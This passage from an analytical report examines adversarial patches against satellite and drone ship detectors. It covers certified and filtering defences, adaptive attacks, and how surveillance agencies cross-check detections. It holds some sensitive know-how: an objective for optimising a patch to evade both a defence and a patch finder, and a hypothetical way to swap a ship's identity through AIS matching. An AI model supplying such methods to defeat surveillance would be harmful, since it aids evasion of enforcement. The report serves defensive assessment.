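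The guarantee also assumes a single patch. With two patches, a line may remove one and leave the other in view. In a harbour with several patched ships, an image half without any patch may show too little of the ship being certified. The proof covers only hidden objects, so an attacker could still cause false alarms. It also requires the correct box, so researchers can calculate what share of a labelled test set is certified, but an operator can't obtain a certificate for a ship in a new image.

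*ObjectSeeker* improved on DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence. With a patch covering 1% of the image and far from the object, DetectorGuard could certify only about 30% of the objects in one collection of everyday photographs and 10% in another. Xiang and colleagues report gains of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, with a performance loss of about 1% on clean images. They tested the method on everyday and driving photographs, and the share of ships it could certify in satellite images is unknown.

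Randomised smoothing combines the detector's results over many noisy copies of the image. Its proof of robustness covers small changes to pixel values, but not a patch that replaces them. In *ARMOR*'s tests, even a patch of plain noise reduced a smoothed detector's average confidence to 0.46.

### Filtering the input

Filters process the whole image without reconstructing the ship. Local Gradient Smoothing, for example, divides the image into overlapping blocks and weakens changes in brightness that exceed a threshold, because many patches contain abrupt changes.

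Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks* that the method depends heavily on its threshold and that good values are hard to find. In their traffic sign tests, they used a threshold of 0.1 for Faster R-CNN and 0.25 for YOLOv8, with different smoothing strengths. Setting the threshold would probably be harder for ships, because a bright hull against dark water and the edges of hatches and cranes also produce abrupt changes. A strong filter could blur the features that the detector needs.

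Patches made with the usual objective already tend to survive filters that remove sharp edges, because the objective's total-variation term favours smooth patterns. *ARMOR* tested SHIELD, a filter based on JPEG compression, on its car images. SHIELD worked well against random noise but gave little protection against the smoother computed patches.

*ODDR* uses statistics rather than sharp edges to find patches. It divides the image into fragments and neutralises those whose features differ from the rest. It was designed for both convolutional and transformer networks. At sea, however, the ship itself may be the most unusual thing in the image, so a filter would have to distinguish a patch on a ship from an ordinary ship on empty water. This problem is rare in everyday photographs.

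### What the tests cover and what the defences cost

Shrestha and colleagues compare 14 defence studies, all of which used flat patches. None tested camouflage that covers a whole object or patterns projected with light. No defence adjusts to the camera's height or angle. This matters for ships because the same panel can look square in one satellite pass and compressed in the next. *Segment and Recover* (2025) similarly argues that existing defences struggle when patches change in scale, position and orientation.

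The review found only one defence evaluated on aerial images, the one by Pathak and colleagues. There are now at least two others. *ARMOR* appeared in August 2026, after the review's search had ended. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) presents Ad_YOLO+ and tests it on a dataset that combines everyday photographs with drone images. The three studies cover drone and street scenes, so they provide little evidence about satellite images of ships.

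Few of the studies report the computational overhead of their defence. According to Shrestha and colleagues, NutNet, which finds and restores patches, adds 8% to the detector's running time, while DetectorGuard roughly doubles it on a single graphics processor. They could not determine the overhead of the defence by Pathak and colleagues, but the paper presenting that defence reports it as about 4% per image.

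Certified masking can take far more computing time. With $k$ lines in each direction, the method of Xiang and colleagues runs the detector $4k+1$ times, or 29 times for the seven lines in the ship example. If a search of satellite images normally takes 1,000 processor hours, NutNet would add 80 hours, while certified masking would add about 28,000 unless the software could share work between the runs. An agency might therefore reserve it for ports or sea areas of particular concern. A drone has a tighter time limit because it has to process each frame on board before the next one arrives.

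*AntiStyler* lists slow processing and worse performance on clean images as common faults of existing defences. For ship detection, worse performance on clean images could easily be the more serious fault. If one ship in 10,000 carries a patch and a defence makes the detector miss an additional 1% of unpatched ships, the detector misses about 100 more ships for each patched ship the defence could recover.

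### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account when computing the patch. If $g$ is the repair or filtering step, the attacker runs the detector on its output and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\mathrm{det}}(f(g(x_{\mathrm{adv}})))+\mu L_{\mathrm{find}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big]$$

alongside the usual penalties for printing and smoothness. The second term applies if the defender also uses a patch finder. $L_{\mathrm{find}}$ is the finder's confidence that a patch is present, and $\mu$ determines how much the attacker cares about avoiding an alert. The optimisation then looks for a pattern that survives the repair, hides the ship and doesn't look like a patch to the finder.

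A repair network like that of Pathak and colleagues would not be especially hard to attack, because an attacker can backpropagate through it as through the detector. JPEG compression and masks with hard edges contain steps that provide no useful gradient, but an attacker can use the real step to compute the image and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. *ARMOR* notes that attackers who knew about the defence have already broken JPEG compression and similar filters.

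Having to evade a defence as well can weaken an adaptive patch, because fewer patterns fool both the ship detector and a patch finder than fool the detector alone. The attacker also needs to know the defence or build a good substitute for it. Nobody appears to have measured how well adaptive patches transfer between defences for ship detectors.

Lee and colleagues include an adaptive attacker in training, alternating between improving a patch against their repair network and improving the network against the patch. They report an mAP of 91.46% on traffic signs under attack, compared with about 22% without a defence. However, three rounds of this training don't rule out a stronger patch computed against the finished network.

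*ARMOR* contains the most detailed adaptive test on overhead images, in which the researchers varied the optimiser, the loss, the training images and the starting pattern. The strongest variant started from random pixels and lowered the hardened detector's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.5. The first attack they tried had therefore made the detector seem better protected than it was.

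Their comparison with other defences was less thorough. For PAD, SHIELD and randomised smoothing, they optimised the patch against the underlying detector without including the defence. Average confidence still fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. Since these defences failed against a patch that wasn't designed to defeat them, a fully adaptive attack would only confirm this. Adaptive attacks matter more for defences that withstand such a patch, as the repair network of Pathak and colleagues partly did, but that network has not yet been tested against one.

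## What the attacks mean for maritime surveillance

Even if a patch defeats a ship detector, the agency using the detector may still find the ship by other means. Most ships report their own positions, radar detects them at night, and people check at least some of the software's results. An attack's harm depends on whether any of these would have found the ship anyway.

### How agencies find ships and check the results

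Maritime agencies get most of their information about ships from the ships themselves. EMSA counted 43.3 million vessel positions a day in 2025, from 152,787 individual vessels. By comparison, it delivered only 16,710 satellite images that year, or about 46 a day.

EMSA matches ships in these images with position reports from AIS, the satellite-based Long Range Identification and Tracking system (LRIT) for larger ships, and the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) for fishing vessels. EMSA's product catalogue lists two categories of results, detected ships that match a report and detected ships that don't. Both categories include only detected ships, so a ship that the software misses appears in neither.

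Analysts could also run the comparison in reverse, checking the image for a detection at each position a ship reports. This would expose a patched ship that still broadcasts, but it would also flag every ship under cloud and every boat too small to detect.

Matching can also go wrong without an attack. EMSA's *The system reports an uncorrelated vessel* explains that the software may fail to match a ship with its own report if the two positions are too far apart. Wei (2025) describes the opposite error in *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, a guide to data from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that maps activity at sea. A detected ship that isn't broadcasting can be matched to the AIS report of another ship that the detector missed.

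In principle, an attacker could use a patch to cause this error on purpose. Suppose a patched ship broadcasts its AIS signal normally while a second ship of similar length sails nearby with its AIS off. The detector finds only the second ship, and the software gives it the first ship's identity. The map then shows one ship that appears to be following the rules. This hypothetical attack would depend on the two ships staying close together.

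Radar and optical satellites are often used together. In what EMSA calls cross-cueing, a radar satellite scans a wide area, and the operator then points an optical satellite at the targets it found. An evasion patch achieves little here, because the radar has already given the ship's position and an empty optical result would look suspicious. A patch that changes the ship's label could do more damage, because the optical image is meant to identify the target.

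EMSA doesn't specify what kind of software detects the ships. The kind matters because a detector that only flags bright pixels, as older radar detectors do, has no learned features for an adversarial patch to exploit. *How accurate is VDS?*, a page about EMSA's vessel detection service, mentions only "automatic algorithms" under human supervision and warns that the service still misses some ships. In a 2026 interview with the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika, the agency was still "looking into" machine learning to categorise and correlate its data.

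### What human review can catch

According to EMSA's catalogue in 2019, a person supervised vessel detection "in some cases". The current page no longer has this qualification, so human review may have become routine. It is less clear whether reviewers examine the whole image, where they could notice a patched ship, or check only the detector's boxes, which lets them remove false alarms but not find ships the detector missed.

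EMSA's *I can see bright white pixels in the SAR image not classified* describes manual verification of radar detections. It lists rocks, icebergs and wave crests as objects that resemble ships, which suggests that removing false alarms is an important part of verification.

Searching whole images by eye would be slow. EMSA's images covered more than 1.5 billion square kilometres of sea in 2025, an average of about 90,000 each. Wide radar scenes account for much of this area. Very high-resolution optical images cover far less, but the catalogue allows only 40 minutes between taking an optical image and reporting the ships detected in it, including time for downloading and processing. Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters*, a sponsored article, reports that many fisheries enforcement agencies lack the staff to go through the data they already have.

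Detection on board satellites could remove human review altogether. IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* (2026) describes chips from the Irish company Ubotica that have flown on ten satellite missions. Software on the satellite analyses each image in orbit, discards useless ones, such as those full of cloud, and prioritises signs of risk. An anomaly can trigger a follow-up by radar, a drone or an uncrewed boat. This description comes largely from the company itself. If such a satellite sent down only images with detections, nobody on the ground could find a ship that the software had missed.

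### Ships that don't broadcast

A missed detection matters most when the ship isn't broadcasting its position, because an image may then be the only record of it. Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of the industrial fishing they mapped between 2017 and 2021 did not appear in public tracking systems. For other vessel activity, the share was 21–30%.

More recent figures for fishing are also high. According to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, two-thirds of the industrial fishing vessels in coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024 did not report their positions publicly. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* is more encouraging, reporting little industrial fishing in strictly protected areas, even by vessels that don't broadcast their positions.

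Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that non-broadcasting vessels accounted for about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

Many of these ships are doing nothing illegal. The law does not require every boat to broadcast (ESA, *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked*, 2024). In the European Union, for example, fishing vessels must use AIS only if they are longer than 15 m. Some ships may also report through VMS, and governments often keep VMS data private.

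All these figures depend on satellite detection, so a ship that neither broadcasts nor is detected in an image isn't counted. If patches ever came into use, the statistics on untracked ships would leave out the ships that carried them.

Much of the world's optical ship monitoring is probably safe from printed patterns because its images are too coarse to show them clearly. Global Fishing Watch (2026) reports that adding optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites roughly tripled its detection capacity and revealed boats that radar had missed. These images have 10 m pixels, so most deck patches would cover only a pixel or two.

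### Where a missed or mislabelled ship does harm

In fisheries control, one missed detection rarely decides a case. Grist reports that Panama used tracking data and satellite analysis to identify 14 longline vessels that had operated in a protected area over three months. The evidence contributed to the largest seizure for illegal fishing in the country's protected areas. A patch would have had to hide a vessel repeatedly to keep it out of such a case, and a patrol boat or port inspection could still have caught it.

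A tanker that evades sanctions leaves other traces. It has to load and unload somewhere, and it needs a flag and insurance. In 2025, EMSA developed tools to monitor ships with fraudulent flags or questionable insurance, and a patch does not affect those records. Intelligence from allies also helps, as when the French navy used British intelligence to intercept a tanker from Russia in the Mediterranean on 22 January 2026 (Euronews, 2026). A patch might be more useful while two ships transfer oil at sea. If the detector missed one of them, the transfer would look like a single ship lying still.

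Errors in naval warning must be corrected much more quickly. EMSA supplies its maritime picture to three European Union naval operations, in an area that includes the Red Sea, the Horn of Africa and the Mediterranean. If software labels an approaching warship as a cargo vessel, an analyst or a radar track could reveal the error, but the error must be corrected before the ship arrives.

Rescue differs from routine surveillance because the crew of a ship in distress wants to be found, but a crew that had fitted a patch to avoid inspection might not have time to remove it in an emergency. EMSA provided satellite images for 18 search and rescue events in 2025. Human review should work better in a search than in routine surveillance, since the searchers know that a ship is missing and roughly where to look. A patch that causes false detections could still delay them by sending an aircraft to empty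 water.

### Twenty patched ships among a thousand

Suppose a satellite service monitors 1,000 ships, of which 20 carry patches. Its detector finds 95% of ordinary ships and 43% of patched ones. Overall recall is then

$$R=\frac{980\times 0.95+20\times 0.43}{1000}=\frac{931+8.6}{1000}\approx 94\%$$

The patches lower overall recall by only about one percentage point, but each patched ship has a 57% chance of being missed, compared with 5% for an unpatched ship.

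The agency could easily overlook the change. With a sample of 1,000 ships, chance alone typically moves the measured recall by about 0.7 points, and a cloudy month could move it further. The agency also needs to know which ships were present to measure recall. If it relies on AIS for this and the patched ships don't broadcast, they are left out of the sample, and the measured recall stays at 95%.

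The 43% comes from laboratory tests in which Liu, Ding and colleagues pasted patches into image files and had full access to the detectors. The 95% in the example is an assumption, since their detectors had a recall of 99% without a patch. An attacker using a printed patch against an unfamiliar detector would probably have less success. If recall for patched ships fell only to 80%, each would have a 20% chance of being missed and overall recall would be 94.7%.

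A second or third satellite pass may not find a ship that the first one missed, because the ship carries the same patch each time and the images usually go to the same detector. If the patch is the right size for the deck and happens to work against that detector, it is likely to work again on the next pass. If the passes were independent, the chance of missing the ship three times would be 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19%, but the real chance is probably higher.

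The table compares three cases. In the middle case, half of the patched ships have a patch that suits them well and are missed on 90% of passes, while the other half are missed on 24%, so the average is still 57%.

| Number of passes | Independent passes | Patches that suit some ships better | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 19% | 37% | 57% |
| 5 | 6% | 30% | 57% |

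Each figure is the chance that the detector misses a patched ship on every pass. The true value probably lies between the two extremes, because only some conditions change from pass to pass. The ship may turn, or its deck may be wet, but Sentinel-2 always passes at around 10:30 a.m. local time, so the sun is at a similar height on visits in the same season. Wei also notes that neighbouring Sentinel-2 images overlap, so the same ship can appear in two images. Because these are taken seconds apart, the second adds little to the chance of detecting the ship.

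Even a patch that suits its ship becomes unreliable over a long period. A satellite that returns every five days makes 18 passes in three months. If the skies stay clear and the ship has a 90% chance of being missed on each pass, it has only about a 15% chance of never being detected.

Adding a different sensor helps more than another pass by the same one. If an optical pass missed 57% of patched ships and a radar pass independently missed 10%, both would miss only 5.7%. The radar pass would then add about as much protection as four further independent optical passes. To counter this, the attacker would need a separate radar attack, which Zhang and colleagues have tested only on image files.

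Radar has difficulty detecting small boats and covers the sea less often than AIS, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). These gaps are of limited help to someone using a patch, because a ship with room for a large patch is generally easy to detect by radar. The boats that radar has trouble detecting usually have little room for a pattern that an optical satellite could resolve.

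### What else a crew could do

Switching off AIS is free and takes seconds, and many crews already do it. *Now you see them*, from Florida International University, describes a study of more than 3,600 journeys off West Africa in which fishing vessels appeared to have disabled AIS intentionally. The gaps in AIS data clustered in the Gulf of Guinea and near the outer edges of countries' fishing zones, where patrol resources are limited.

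A ship that keeps broadcasting AIS still gives away its position, so a patch could only supplement the tactic of disabling AIS, by hiding the ship from optical satellites as well. The gap in AIS can still raise suspicion. Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) presents 11 indicators of fishing risk based on AIS data, including suspected disabling. The indicators don't prove wrongdoing, but they help authorities decide which ships to inspect.

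A crew can also evade optical satellites in simpler ways that require no knowledge of the detector. It can work at night or under cloud, and it can look up when a satellite with a fixed schedule will pass. Ordinary paint can change a ship's appearance without attracting much attention.

The patch has to work against a detector that the crew has probably never seen. EMSA buys images from several satellite operators, and in 2025 it added eight very high-resolution optical satellites to its portfolio. If the services that supply those images use different detectors, a patch that fools one may fail against another. The agency may also retrain or replace its software without announcing it.

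A large patch would be hard to hide from people. Coastguards, port inspectors and other crews could notice several hundred square metres of brightly coloured film, as could the operators of EMSA's drones, which flew on 1,252 operational days in 2025. The pattern could also make the ship easier to track, because analysts could search later images for the distinctive panel on its deck.

A patch therefore seems a poor investment for an ordinary fishing crew. It makes more sense for a state that has obtained the detector's weights and wants to hide a valuable ship from a system with one optical sensor and no human review. An armed drone that selects its own targets would be closer to such a system than a maritime agency's surveillance is.

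### Painted trucks and ships

The best-known recent attempt to confuse image recognition with paint was also a response to drones. In 2026, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had painted bold stripes on military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles there with drones, including the US-made Hornet. The Hornet's operator can reportedly choose a target that software may have flagged. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that a person always authorises a strike.

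Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that the stripes painted on trucks would affect a detector if its training images contained no such patterns. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed that the paint could work, but expected each design to work only briefly. Developers can retrain the network on images of striped trucks, and the trucks then need a new pattern. Photographs of a truck with black-and-white swirls suggest that the designs may already be changing.

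These are expert opinions, and RFE/RL gives no figures on how often drones detected trucks with and without stripes. Nothing indicates that anyone computed the stripes to fool a particular neural network, so they would work by making the truck look unfamiliar. Comparing a computed pattern with ordinary stripes of the same size and contrast could separate the effect of exploiting a network from the effect of unfamiliarity.

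The same distinction applies to an earlier Russian measure, the tyres placed on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. The tyres cover and break up the aircraft's outline, so this is closer to occlusion than to a computed patch. RFE/RL also mentions outlines of submarines and aircraft that Russia painted on its bases as false targets for incoming missiles.

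In the First World War, British and American ships wore dazzle camouflage, large contrasting shapes meant to make it harder for a submarine crew looking through a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed. A modern detector that had never been trained on such ships might also have trouble with them, but that would be a side effect of a design intended to confuse people.

Navies still experiment with how ships appear in sensor data. In September 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory floated panels with camouflage coatings on water to imitate ships, as Pasquini (2026) describes in *Naval Research Lab Sharpens Navy's Sights with a Domain-Centric Path for Smarter Sensing*. One aim was to make naval vessels more likely to survive. The experiment tested coatings rather than the computed patterns used in adversarial patches, and it used hyperspectral imaging, which records many narrow bands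 of the spectrum. The same kind of sensor could in principle help reveal a patch, because printed film may differ from painted steel in bands that an ordinary camera doesn't record.

None of these cases is a confirmed use of an adversarial patch on a ship in service. Someone may have tried one without it becoming public, since a patch that worked would leave no detection to investigate, and a navy that discovered one on a foreign ship might keep it secret.
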